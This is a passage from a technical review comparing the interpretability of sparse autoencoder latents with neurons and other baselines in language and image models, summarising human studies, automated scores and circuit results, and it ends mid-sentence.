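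Bands of equal width also give rare strong activations as much weight as common weak ones. Most of a latent's activations are usually weak, so the median of 12 describes a sample with a larger share of strong activations than the latent produces on ordinary text. This is reasonable if strong activations matter most to the model's output, but it makes the latents look somewhat cleaner than they usually are.

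### What one rater and one small model can show

A gap between 0 and 12 on a 14-point scale is too large to be due to chance in which units Jermyn rated. Rater bias is harder to rule out. Jermyn was studying latents because he and his colleagues thought they would be better units than neurons, and he had helped write the rubric. Blinding prevents this bias only if he could not recognize latents by their sparsity. There was no second rater, so it is unknown how closely another person would have agreed with him.

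The rubric suits a one-layer model unusually well. The only MLP layer is also the last, so each latent acts directly on next-token prediction, and a rater can check an interpretation against the tokens the latent promotes. In a deeper model, later layers can transform a latent's contribution before it reaches the output, so the tokens it promotes may be a poor guide to what it does. Neurons may also be easier to interpret in a larger model. With 512 neurons to cover everything in the Pile, it isn't surprising that most respond to mixtures.

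Ratings of single units also don't measure how much of the layer the latents account for. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. The other 21% depends on something in the activations that the dictionary does not reproduce, and rating its latents would not reveal what that is.

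### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. For the comparison with neurons, they used a dictionary of about one million latents, fewer than 300 of which were active on an average token.

They first tested whether residual-stream latents were just copies of single neurons in earlier MLP layers. They took a random subset of latents and correlated each one's activations with those of every earlier neuron. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also looked at the best-matching neurons for a random set of latents and found almost no resemblance in meaning. This is good evidence that most latents don't simply copy neurons, although it doesn't show whether latents or neurons are easier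 to interpret.

Templeton and colleagues inspected random samples of 50 latents and 50 neurons. The neurons seemed much less interpretable and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. The paper doesn't describe a rubric, the number of raters or any blinding, so this judgment is the informed impression of people who built the dictionary. The team then had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, score 100 latents and 100 neurons for interpretability, and the latents again did better.

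The comparison extends the earlier result to a much larger model. However, its latents describe the residual stream, which combines the outputs of all earlier layers, while its neurons belong to single MLP layers. This difference in location could explain some of the gap. A closer test would compare neurons with latents trained on the same MLP activations, as Bricken and colleagues did.

Templeton and colleagues also found that weak activations were less specific. They offer several possible reasons, including that a latent might respond weakly to related ideas, as their Golden Gate Bridge latent seems to do with other San Francisco landmarks. They also describe a latent that responds to errors in computer code, which they tested on bugs in several programming languages. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that this latent also fires on many things that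 aren't code errors, so an alarm based on it would go off too often. Raising the threshold would remove false alarms but miss some real errors. The post also suggests stating what fraction of a latent's activations falls in each band of activation strength, so that readers can tell whether the clean examples are common or rare.

### Sparse feature circuits in Pythia-70M

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used latents to trace how Pythia-70M performs particular tasks, and also collected human ratings. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, with 64 latents per dimension.

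Raters saw the tokens that activated a unit most, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when Marks and colleagues removed the unit, and example passages with the activations shaded in blue. They wrote a description, then rated the unit's interpretability and the complexity of its meaning from 0 to 100. Marks and colleagues rated random units and also the 30 units with the largest estimated effect on each of two tasks. One task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The other was classifying people's professions from short biographies. The mean interpretability ratings were:

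| Units rated | Coordinates | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Top 30 for subject–verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Top 30 for professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Marks and colleagues use "neurons", the units in the middle column, to mean any coordinates of an activation vector, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before them. These coordinates appear to come from the same attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual streams as the latents, which makes them a weaker baseline than MLP neurons. Cunningham and colleagues found, using automated scores, that residual-stream coordinates can be no more interpretable than random directions.

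Random latents scored 20 points higher than random coordinates, but still only about halfway up the scale. The advantage was much smaller than in the one-layer model, though the two studies differ in model, rubric and baseline, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible. The advantage was larger among the units that most affected the profession classifier, where latents scored 81.5 and coordinates scored 36.0, barely above random coordinates. Latents selected for their effect on a task may therefore be easier to interpret than typical latents, which is encouraging for tracing circuits. However, readers who see only the latents in a published circuit would then overestimate how interpretable the dictionary is.

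Marks and colleagues recruited the raters, machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, from the Slack channel of ARENA, an AI safety training program. They don't report how many people took part or whether the raters knew which units were latents. They acknowledge that the choice of raters influenced the results and expect that a random sample of people would vary more. They also noticed that raters often described a unit by its topic, such as politics, and missed a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. This may partly explain why the latents for subject–verb agreement scored lower than those for professions.

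### Intruder tests on latents

More recent human studies tend not to compare latents with neurons. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used an intruder test to avoid relying on written descriptions, since a latent might be easy to recognize but hard to describe. They trained four autoencoders on the MLP outputs of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model, and took the test themselves for 56 latents.

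Each trial used five 32-token passages. Four activated the latent, and their activating tokens were marked. The fifth, the intruder, activated other latents but not this one, and random tokens in it were marked. The four activating passages came from the same tenth of the latent's activations, ranked by strength. Each tenth holds the same number of activations, so an average over all ten weights weak activations by how often they occur in ordinary text. The equal-width bands in the one-layer study did not do this.

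Paulo and Belrose found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30%, close to chance, for one in seven. These figures for single latents are rough because most are based on 10 to 20 trials. With ten trials, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. On a smaller set of 40 latents, two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87, although each latent had only three to five trials.

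In a variant of the test, all five passages activated the latent, but one activated it more strongly or more weakly than the rest. If a latent only detected whether one concept was present, strongly and weakly activating passages would look alike and the odd one out would be hard to find. The language model Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating passage among strong ones 51% of the time, but did no better than chance at finding a strongly activating passage among weak ones. So for at least some latents, a description based on strong activations doesn't fit weak ones.

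*C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way of training sparse autoencoders, includes a still smaller user study. To check the automated judge, the language model GPT-5-mini, three people wrote descriptions and predicted activations for 30 Gemma 2 2B latents from two kinds of autoencoder, making 450 predictions each. They agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3% of predictions, and the scores based on human and model judgments correlated at 0.74. Neither this study nor the one by Paulo and Belrose included neurons, so they can show that many latents are readable, but not that latents are more readable than neurons.

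### Latents with misleading descriptions

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using published autoencoders with about 32,000 latents per layer. They inspected selected latents by hand. For each one, they wrote short passages to test the description that a language model had written, then changed the latent's strength to see how this affected Llama's output.

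Some latents behaved as described. A latent for mentions of coffee fired on passages about it in English, German and Japanese, and became more active as test sentences came closer to the topic, but it missed specialized words such as "portafilter" and "crema". Latents for sadness, phrases such as "would have" and lists also matched their descriptions.

Other latents fired on more than their labels described. A second latent labeled as referring to coffee also fired on "coffin". Suppressing it while the model completed a sentence about a funeral made the model use "casket" instead. A latent labeled as referring to Morocco fired more generally on words containing the letters "mor". Another, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fired just as readily on the exposure of a photograph.

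Ronge and colleagues consider several explanations: the latent may combine several concepts, the description may be wrong, or steering may have failed. For the coffee and Morocco latents, a wrong description seems most likely to me, because "words that begin with coff" is easy to understand and matches both the activations and the effect of steering. A rater who noticed the spelling pattern could rate such a latent highly, but it would be poor evidence that the model represents coffee along that direction.

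Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample and present their cases as warnings against generalizing from successful examples. Because they chose the latents themselves, their results don't measure how often descriptions are wrong. They also did not collect ratings or inspect neurons for comparison.

### A large human study with images

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest direct comparison, which used two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The study recruited 481 people online, collected 16,835 responses, and analyzed data from the 392 participants who passed checks for attention and completion time. No human comparison of latents and neurons in a language model appears to be nearly as large. The results don't show that latents are more readable in language models, but the method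 is worth following because the same problems can arise with text.

Each participant judged only neurons or only dictionary directions. In each trial, they saw nine images that strongly activated the unit on one side of the screen and nine that activated it least on the other. Two new images appeared between the sets, and the participant chose the one that belonged with the strongly activating set. Guessing would be right half the time. Each participant did 40 trials, each with a different unit.

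Colin and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization instead of sparse autoencoders. This method approximates a layer's activations as sums of a few directions, with no negative numbers in the directions or their strengths. For each of 80 neurons in each network, they took the 300 images that activated it most and factorized the whole layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. This choice probably favors the dictionary, since the other nine directions may be less coherent.

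The first experiment followed earlier work and had a confound. If a neuron responds to fish scales, the images that activate it most show fish, and those that activate it least might all show dogs. A participant can then pick the new image of a fish without noticing the scales. The task would measure whether people can tell fish from dogs, and a high score would be weak evidence about the neuron. Language studies have the same problem when the texts that don't activate a unit come from unrelated topics.

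To control for this, Colin and colleagues looked at the categories of the strongly activating images and searched the 400 least activating images for ones in the same categories. If there weren't enough, they moved up to broader categories. In the fish example, the contrasting images would then also show fish, or at least similar animals, and the participant would have to notice the scales. They managed this for all but one unit. The share of correct choices was:

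| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no control | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50, with control | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16, with control | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

The dictionary kept its advantage with the control in place, and on ResNet50 the advantage was larger than without the control. Each experiment had different participants, so some of that increase may be due to chance. Colin and colleagues inspected the controlled trials and judged that the control had only partly worked. Participants recognized the dictionary's patterns more reliably in deeper layers of both networks, but neurons showed no clear trend with depth.

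Neurons did much better here than in the one-layer transformer, where the median neuron got no points, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Colin and colleagues showed only images from the top of the activation range, drawing the nine reference images from the 150 strongest. A neuron could therefore do well by responding to one clear pattern when very active, even if it responded to several others when less active. Colin's participants had to recognize a pattern, while Jermyn had to state one and check it against weaker activations.

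Colin and colleagues take their results as support for superposition, and argue that ResNet50 has more of it because its dictionary directions are spread across more neurons. But features that don't outnumber the neurons are also spread across many of them if they are rotated away from the neuron directions. Each dictionary in the study had only ten directions, far fewer than the layer had neurons, so people can prefer dictionary directions to neurons even when the dictionary is not overcomplete.

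The human comparisons in language models leave the same possibility open. Bricken, Templeton, Marks and their colleagues asked raters to compare latents with neurons or other coordinates, but not with independent components. Independent components are the baseline best suited to finding features that are merely rotated, and other researchers have annotated them by hand.

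## Automated scores for latents and neurons

Language models can score far more units than people can, and in automated comparisons, as in human ones, latents are easier to describe than MLP neurons. The size of the gap varies a lot between models and between tests. Some researchers defend neurons on other grounds, mainly that a small number of them can account for how a model performs a task.

### Predicting activations in the one-layer transformer

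Bricken and colleagues scored the latents and neurons of their one-layer transformer with Claude 2, an Anthropic language model. For each unit, Claude received 49 short passages labeled with activations. Ten came from the band of strongest activations, two from each of 12 other bands, and five were random. The remaining ten contained the tokens that activate the unit most, but in other contexts. Claude also received the next tokens that the unit promotes and suppresses most. It then wrote a short description of the unit. In a new conversation without the original passages, Claude used the description to predict the activation of every token, on a scale from 0 to 9, in 60 new passages of nine tokens each, for a total of 540 predictions per unit.

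Twenty of the 60 passages again showed the unit's top tokens out of context, as hard negatives that penalize overly broad descriptions.

The score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual activations, which is the Pearson coefficient computed on ranks. Predictions can therefore score well if they put the tokens in the right order, even if the predicted sizes are off. Latents scored significantly higher than neurons, and the Pearson coefficient gave almost the same result. A formatting error occasionally replaced the short description with Claude's whole chain of reasoning, which could leak specific words to the predictor. This happened for 19% of neurons and 13% of latents, so any benefit would have gone mostly to the neurons. Scores with and without the error did not differ significantly.

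These 60 passages contain far more activations than ordinary text does. To correct for that, Bricken and colleagues also computed a weighted score. Tokens from random passages get a weight of 1. Tokens from an activation band get the weight

$$w = d \cdot p ,$$

where $d$ is the fraction of all tokens on which the unit fires and $p$ is the share of its nonzero activations that fall in that band. The out-of-context passages get the weight of the top band.

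If a latent fires on one token in 10,000, each token outside the random passages weighs at most 0.0001. The 450 such tokens together weigh at most 0.045, while the 90 random tokens together weigh 90. The weighted score therefore depends almost entirely on the random tokens, where the latent hardly ever fires. Bricken and colleagues point out that this favors descriptions that are too narrow, because predicting zero nearly everywhere scores well, and that even a few false positives lower the score sharply.

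With this weighting, many latents scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Bricken and colleagues suggest this is because neurons had more nonzero activations in the random passages on which to test their descriptions. On average, 88% of a latent's activations in those passages were zero, compared with 54% of a neuron's. The 88% figure is puzzling because Bricken and colleagues give typical firing rates for latents of one token in a thousand or fewer, which would leave at least 99.9% of activations at zero. The random passages may have contained more nonzero activations than ordinary text.

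The clear advantage in activation scores appears on a test that oversamples cases where a unit is active. That test is reasonable for understanding what a unit responds to, but it gives weaker evidence that the descriptions can predict activity on ordinary text.

### Predicting next tokens

A unit's activations depend on the text as well as on the model. Words and topics cluster in any large collection of text, and a dictionary could pick up these clusters even if the model did nothing with them. Bricken and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which looks at what a unit does to the model's output. In a one-layer transformer, a unit with direction $d$ changes the scores of all possible next tokens in proportion to

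$$v = W_U W_{\text{out}}\, d ,$$

where $W_{\text{out}}$ maps MLP activations back to the residual stream and $W_U$ maps the residual stream to one score per token in the vocabulary. (This leaves out a final rescaling of the residual stream.) For a neuron, $d$ has a 1 in that neuron's place and zeros elsewhere, so the same calculation works for both kinds of unit.

Claude received 100 tokens and the unit's description from the first test. Fifty of the tokens were random, and the other fifty ranked 11th to 60th among those the unit promotes most. For each token, Claude judged whether the unit would plausibly make it more likely. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons. The medians were 74% and 53%, so the typical neuron was barely above chance and a minority of better ones raised the average.

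The tokens that the latents promote fit the latents' descriptions, which is evidence that the model itself uses something close to the latents' directions. Bricken and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on MLP activations, without $W_{\text{out}}$ or $W_U$, so training did not favor directions with a coherent effect on the output. If the latents reflected only patterns in the text, there would be no reason to expect the promoted tokens to fit the descriptions.

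The two halves of the test are not fully independent, though, because Claude had seen the ten most promoted tokens when it wrote the description. A good score could come partly from the next fifty tokens resembling the first ten, even if the description gives little information about when the unit fires. Such a score would still show that the direction has a consistent effect, which most neurons seem to lack. The method also depends on the model having one layer, for the same reason as the human rubric.

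### Sparsity as an alternative explanation

A latent is inactive on most text, while many neurons in the one-layer transformer fired on nearly half of the tokens in random passages. This difference can raise a score even if the directions are equally good.

Suppose a neuron is active on 400 of 1,000 texts. It is strongly active on 20, all about baseball, and weakly active on the other 380, which have nothing in common. Its description is "baseball", and no text outside those 20 mentions the sport. A judge uses this description to classify 100 activating texts, about five of which are about baseball, and 100 non-activating texts. It accepts only the five baseball texts, so its accuracy is $(5 + 100)/200 \approx 0.53$, hardly better than guessing. If every weak activation is set to zero, the neuron is active only on the 20 baseball texts, and the judge classifies all of them correctly, along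 with 20 non-activating texts. Its accuracy is then 1.0, although the neuron's direction is the same.

A sparse autoencoder sets weak latent activations to zero, through the negative bias or the TopK rule. If researchers keep the neurons' weak activations, part of the latents' advantage may come from this difference alone. They can control for it by keeping only the $k$ most active neurons on each token. If the neurons then score as well as the latents, removing weak activations explains the gap.

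The cut does not fix the score of a truly polysemantic neuron. If ten of its 20 strong texts are about baseball and ten are in Korean, a judge given the description "baseball" accepts only the ten baseball texts and rejects all 20 non-activating ones, for an accuracy of 0.75. The score would recover only if the description named both patterns.

### Latents against the most active neurons

Paulo and colleagues ran this control on two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They drew each unit's activating texts evenly from ten levels of activation, added as many non-activating texts, and used Llama 3.1 70B to describe and judge. The median scores were:

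| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma, top 32 neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, top 256 neurons per token | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama, 262,000 latents, residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, 262,000 latents, MLP output | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama, top 32 neurons per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama, top 256 neurons per token | 0.54 | 0.53 |

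Llama's neurons score only slightly above the 0.51 for unrelated descriptions, and no better than an autoencoder with random, untrained directions, which scored 0.55 and 0.54. Gemma's neurons score clearly above that level but well below its latents.

Keeping 32 neurons instead of 256 raised the scores by at most 0.03, so sparsity is unlikely to explain gaps of 0.11 to 0.30. A rough estimate of how often each unit is active supports this. An MLP layer in Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons, so if the neurons in the table are those of one layer, the average neuron is among the top 32 on about 0.2% of tokens. The 16,000-latent dictionaries have 32 to 73 latents active per token, so for most layers the average latent is active on 0.2% to 0.3% of tokens. At nearly the same sparsity, the latents still score 0.11 higher on both tests.

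The interquartile ranges of the fuzzing scores for neurons and latents overlap in Gemma but not in Llama. In Gemma, a quarter of the neurons scored 0.70 or higher, while a quarter of the latents in the larger dictionary scored 0.67 or lower, so some neurons are easier to describe than some latents. In Llama, the upper quartile for neurons was 0.62 and the lower quartile for MLP latents was 0.69. The gap in either model may not be typical, since Llama's neurons score much lower than Gemma's and it isn't clear why.

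The top-k rule has two weaknesses as a control. It keeps a neuron on a given token only if few other neurons are more active, so it may rarely keep a neuron with a clean pattern but modest activations. It also equalizes sparsity but not how much of the layer the kept units account for. Thirty-two neurons might leave out most of what an MLP layer does, while a dictionary is trained to reproduce it.

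### Thresholded neurons

Setting all activations below a fixed threshold to zero also makes neurons sparse. One token may then keep many active neurons and another only a few. Raising the threshold makes the remaining activations easier to describe but loses more of the layer's activity.

In 2025, researchers used this baseline to judge transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Some transcoders work on one layer, while cross-layer transcoders write to several. The researchers varied the threshold to get a curve of trade-offs for neurons instead of a single score. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the best points on that curve, and cross-layer transcoders did best.

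When neurons were counted as active only above a high enough threshold, they reached roughly the same automated interpretability scores as the smallest transcoder dictionaries. The transcoders still offer a better combination of interpretability and coverage. The top-k comparison can't show this advantage because it scores the units without measuring how much of the layer they capture.

### Compact circuits of neurons

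Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make another case for neurons, based on what a model needs to perform a task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they argue that earlier researchers underrated neurons by testing the wrong coordinates, those of the MLP layer's output after its second matrix, where there is no privileged basis. Marks and colleagues' human raters judged baselines of this kind.

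Arora and colleagues, most of whom work at the research lab Transluce, used Marks and colleagues' subject–verb agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. Each example is a pair of sentences that differ in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and the measure $m$ is how much the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one. They ranked units by their estimated effect on $m$ and took the top ones as a circuit. Then they set all other units to their average activation and computed

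$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})} ,$$

where $m(\text{nothing})$ is the value with every unit set to its average. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the fully averaged model by 0 and the circuit alone by 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure does the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving the rest alone. It should be near 0, because otherwise the circuit has missed units that can do the same job.

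Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates with the same performance, but still somewhat larger than circuits of latents. Arora and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients, the usual method for ranking units, with RelP. Integrated gradients averages gradients at several points between the two sentences, while RelP computes a single gradient in a copy of the model with its nonlinear parts frozen at their current values. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, and neurons matched latents. Arora and colleagues report further evidence for the same conclusion from Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

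The comparison favored the latents in one respect. An autoencoder never reproduces the activations exactly, and a latent circuit could include the leftover error as one unit, even though that error is a whole vector that nobody has explained. Using neurons directly leaves no such error, which Arora and colleagues consider a major advantage.

These results don't measure whether the neurons are interpretable, so compact circuits are compatible with poor automated scores. A neuron that responds to citations, Korean text and plural subjects may be very useful for subject–verb agreement in short English sentences, where its other triggers never come up. Arora and colleagues partly address meaning in a second task, in which the model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons that represent steps such as going from the city to its state, and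 changing those groups changed the answer. This supports describing neurons in groups and within a task, while the scores of Paulo and colleagues concern single neurons across all kinds of text.

### Separating facts in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) report a less favorable result for latents in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They tested whether one set of units holds a city's country and another set its continent. To change the country, they ran the model on "Tokyo", copied the values of selected units into a run on "Toronto", and checked whether the model now placed Toronto in Japan but still in North America. They used 70% of the examples, which covered 40 cities, to train the algorithm that selected the units. The final score averages the accuracy on countries and on continents.

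Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. The results at layer 1, for the task of changing the country and keeping the continent, were:

| Units | Country | Continent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinates | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| OpenAI's autoencoder | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Best of the other three autoencoders | 86 | 33 | 59 |
| Directions learned with supervision | 94 | 93 | 94 |

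Only OpenAI's TopK autoencoder came close to the coordinates, scoring 70 against their 73 at layer 5. The other three did worse throughout, partly because their reconstructions damaged the model's knowledge even without any copying.

The tie at the top may not mean much, because the coordinates and the best autoencoder may both have failed to separate country from continent. To change the country, the algorithm copied 89% of the coordinates. Copying all of them would make the model treat Toronto as Tokyo, so it would always get the country right but get the continent right only when the two cities share one. If a little under half of the city pairs share a continent, the result would look like the one for coordinates. In the reverse task, the algorithm copied only 12% of the coordinates, and the model kept the country 97% of the time but gave the new continent only 48% of the time, which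 is about what copying nothing would produce.

The supervised method succeeded, so the facts are separable. It rotates the residual stream and picks orthogonal directions, so it uses no more directions than the space has dimensions. The coordinates failed here because the facts are rotated away from them, and superposition is not needed to explain the failure.

### Models built for readable neurons

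If neurons are hard to describe because of how models learn, researchers can change the model instead of adding a dictionary afterwards. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, trained language models on an architecture called CRATE, in which each layer computes something like a sparse autoencoder's code. It takes the vector $Z$ that comes out of attention and repeats the step

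$$A_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(A_{k-1} - \eta D^{\top}(D A_{k-1} - Z) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

twice, starting from $A_0 = 0$. Here $D$ is a learned dictionary with four times as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions, $\eta$ is a step size and $\lambda$ sets a threshold. The first step gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(\eta D^{\top} Z - \eta\lambda)$, which is the encoder of an autoencoder with a shared matrix. The layer then passes on $D A_2$, so the model computes with the code itself and there is no reconstruction error.

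Bai and Ma compared the entries of $A_2$ with the neurons of GPT-2 models of the same depth. They scored both using simulation on longer texts, either top-and-random or random only, and a version of Bricken and colleagues' test on short passages. The table gives the average score for CRATE and then for GPT-2, on a scale where a perfect correlation is 100.

| Layers | Top-and-random | Random only | Short passages |
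|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE's neurons scored higher than GPT-2's in every model with more than one layer, and at six layers their random-only score was double GPT-2's. But all of the scores are very low, and at 12 layers the advantage almost disappears on two of the three tests. CRATE also predicts text somewhat less well than GPT-2.

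Autoencoders changed the scores much more, raising the short-passage score by 38.1 points for GPT-2 and 34.8 for CRATE. On the longer top-and-random texts, the score rose by 6.5 points for GPT-2 but fell by 10.2 for CRATE. Bai and Ma attribute the latents' low scores on long texts to their being inactive on nearly 99% of tokens. The ranking of latents and neurons can thus depend on passage length, even with the same models and general procedure.

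Other projects build sparsity into the model in different ways. *TopK Language Models* (2025) applies the TopK rule in all but the last two layers and reports neurons that stand for specific concepts, without a separate autoencoder. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* forces most of the model's weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The resulting circuits often contain neurons that match natural concepts, but the models lose capability. A forum post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results but argues that the pruning method yields circuits that misrepresent how the model works. These projects show that training can produce more readable neurons, but not whether the neurons of ordinary models are readable.

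### The number of units

Most of these comparisons average over units, and having many more latents than neurons affects some of the results. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from another random starting point and matched each latent with the one in the second model that had the most similar activity. The median correlation was 0.72 for latents and 0.46 for neurons. Each latent had about eight times as many candidates as each neuron, which favors latents, but that alone is unlikely to produce correlations as high as 0.72.

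Larger dictionaries also tend to score better. In Gemma, increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to 131,000 latents widened its lead over the top 32 neurons on fuzzing from 0.11 to 0.14. One likely reason is that a larger dictionary splits the same material among narrower latents, which are easier to describe. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one latent for base64 text, and the one with 4,096 latents had three. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. If those latents are easy to describe, each raises the average score, while a neuron that fires on "the" in all of those contexts counts only once.

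## Comparisons with principal components, independent components and random directions

Comparing latents with principal and independent components tests whether latents score higher than neurons only because the model's features are rotated away from the neuron axes. Cunningham et al. (2023) found that latents scored higher than both kinds of component in most layers. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that this comparison underrated independent component analysis (ICA) because earlier researchers had fitted it badly.

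### Latents and four baselines in Pythia-70M

Pythia-70M has six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders with an expansion factor of 2, which gives 1,024 latents per layer. They used their simulation protocol to score 150 latents and 150 units from each of four baselines: residual-stream coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components.

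In the early layers, latents scored far higher than all four baselines, but their lead shrank with depth. In layer 4 (counting from 0), independent components scored about as well as latents, and in layer 5, the last, latents had hardly any advantage. Independent components were the best of the four baselines.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or that later units may be harder to describe from the texts that activate them. For example, one layer 5 latent fires inside parentheses, and the next tokens its direction promotes most are all forms of the closing parenthesis. GPT-4 was given only the activating texts, which may have little else in common, so it could easily miss the pattern. If the test misses such patterns for every kind of unit, all methods will have low and similar scores in the last layers. The narrowing gap would then be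 weak evidence that ICA finds equally good directions there.

### Scores between and within fragments

In the paper, residual-stream coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a forum post from earlier in 2023, reports preliminary results in which layer 2 coordinates were clearly more interpretable than random directions and as interpretable as the average latent. The post attributes this to the mixture of highly activating and random fragments used for scoring.

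Suppose a coordinate stays near 8 throughout any fragment that consists mostly of numbers, and near 1 elsewhere. GPT-4 describes it as "numeric values, sequences, and lists", and the simulator predicts 8 for every token in the number-filled fragments and 1 for all other tokens. The correlation across all ten fragments is close to 1. But the description doesn't help predict which tokens within a fragment have higher values, which a researcher needs to know to follow how the model processes a sentence. Latents beat every baseline on both kinds of fragment when the two were scored separately. Their lead on random fragments alone is therefore important support for the paper's main result.

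The post also reports higher scores for latents shared by separately trained dictionaries. Some of these have very simple descriptions, such as "instances of the indefinite article 'a'", so dictionaries may agree most on frequent, simple patterns.

### The effect of thresholds

Latents have thresholds, which principal and independent components lack. To test whether this explains why latents are more interpretable, Cunningham and colleagues kept only the $K$ most active principal or independent components on each token. They set $K$ to the average number of active latents in a dictionary with as many latents as the activations have dimensions. This closed only a small part of the gap in interpretability.

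The earlier post tested latents without their bias, using a dictionary for an MLP layer. These latents still beat neurons and random directions on the usual mixture of fragments, but on random fragments alone their descriptions became essentially useless for predicting activations. Adding a negative bias to neurons and random directions raised their scores slightly at best. It seems that the autoencoder does find better directions, but that a latent also needs its threshold to be predictable on ordinary text. The top-$K$ check used the default mixture of fragments, so it doesn't settle how much the threshold matters on ordinary text.

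### MLP layers

In MLP layers, many latents were more interpretable than neurons, but many others were dead, meaning they never fired on any of the text. The nonlinearity leaves much of the MLP activation space empty, and a latent can get stuck pointing to a region where activations rarely fall. Latents got stuck even without a sparsity penalty. In the residual stream, dictionaries could grow to at least four times the number of dimensions before dead latents appeared.

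Cunningham and colleagues kept more MLP latents alive by using separate encoder and decoder matrices, but they still could not reliably train overcomplete dictionaries for the middle MLP layers. The dictionaries in their MLP comparison had an expansion factor of 1, so the results show that a layer can have latents that are easier to describe than its neurons, but not that it has more of these latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues reset dead latents during training and got several active latents per neuron in their one-layer model.

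The earlier post includes PCA and ICA results for one MLP layer with 2,048 neurons. Neither method beat the neurons. Roughly the first 30 principal components were highly interpretable, and the rest were no better than neurons. The post scored only the first 40 to 150 units of each kind. For PCA, these are the directions of greatest variance, so the 30 interpretable components raised PCA's average more than they would have in a random sample.

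### Dictionaries smaller than the activation space

Cunningham and colleagues varied the size of their residual-stream dictionaries, from half as many latents as dimensions to eight times as many. Latents in the small dictionaries were about as interpretable as those in the large ones, and they also scored higher than the baselines.

A dictionary with an expansion factor of 0.5 has 256 latents for 512 dimensions, half as many directions as PCA or ICA can return. The latents' higher average score therefore does not depend on having more directions than dimensions, and ICA's inability to return an overcomplete set does not explain its lower scores. The latents most likely score higher because the method searches for directions that are rarely active.

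The scores don't show whether the layer has no more features than dimensions, or has thousands of overlapping features and a small dictionary learns the most common ones.

Cunningham and colleagues argue for larger dictionaries because they reconstruct the activations more accurately. If latents are equally interpretable at every size, a larger dictionary therefore explains more of the layer's activations.

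### Changing one name in a sentence

Researchers can also judge a set of directions by how precisely it lets them change the model's behavior. Cunningham and colleagues compared latents with principal components this way, using the indirect-object task on Pythia-410M. The model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is "Bob".

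For each sentence they wrote a target version with a different indirect object, for example "Vanessa" instead of "Bob". They ran the model on the target sentence and saved the activation $\bar c_{i,j}$ of every latent $j$ at every token $i$. Then they ran the original sentence up to a chosen layer and replaced the residual-stream vector $x_i$ with

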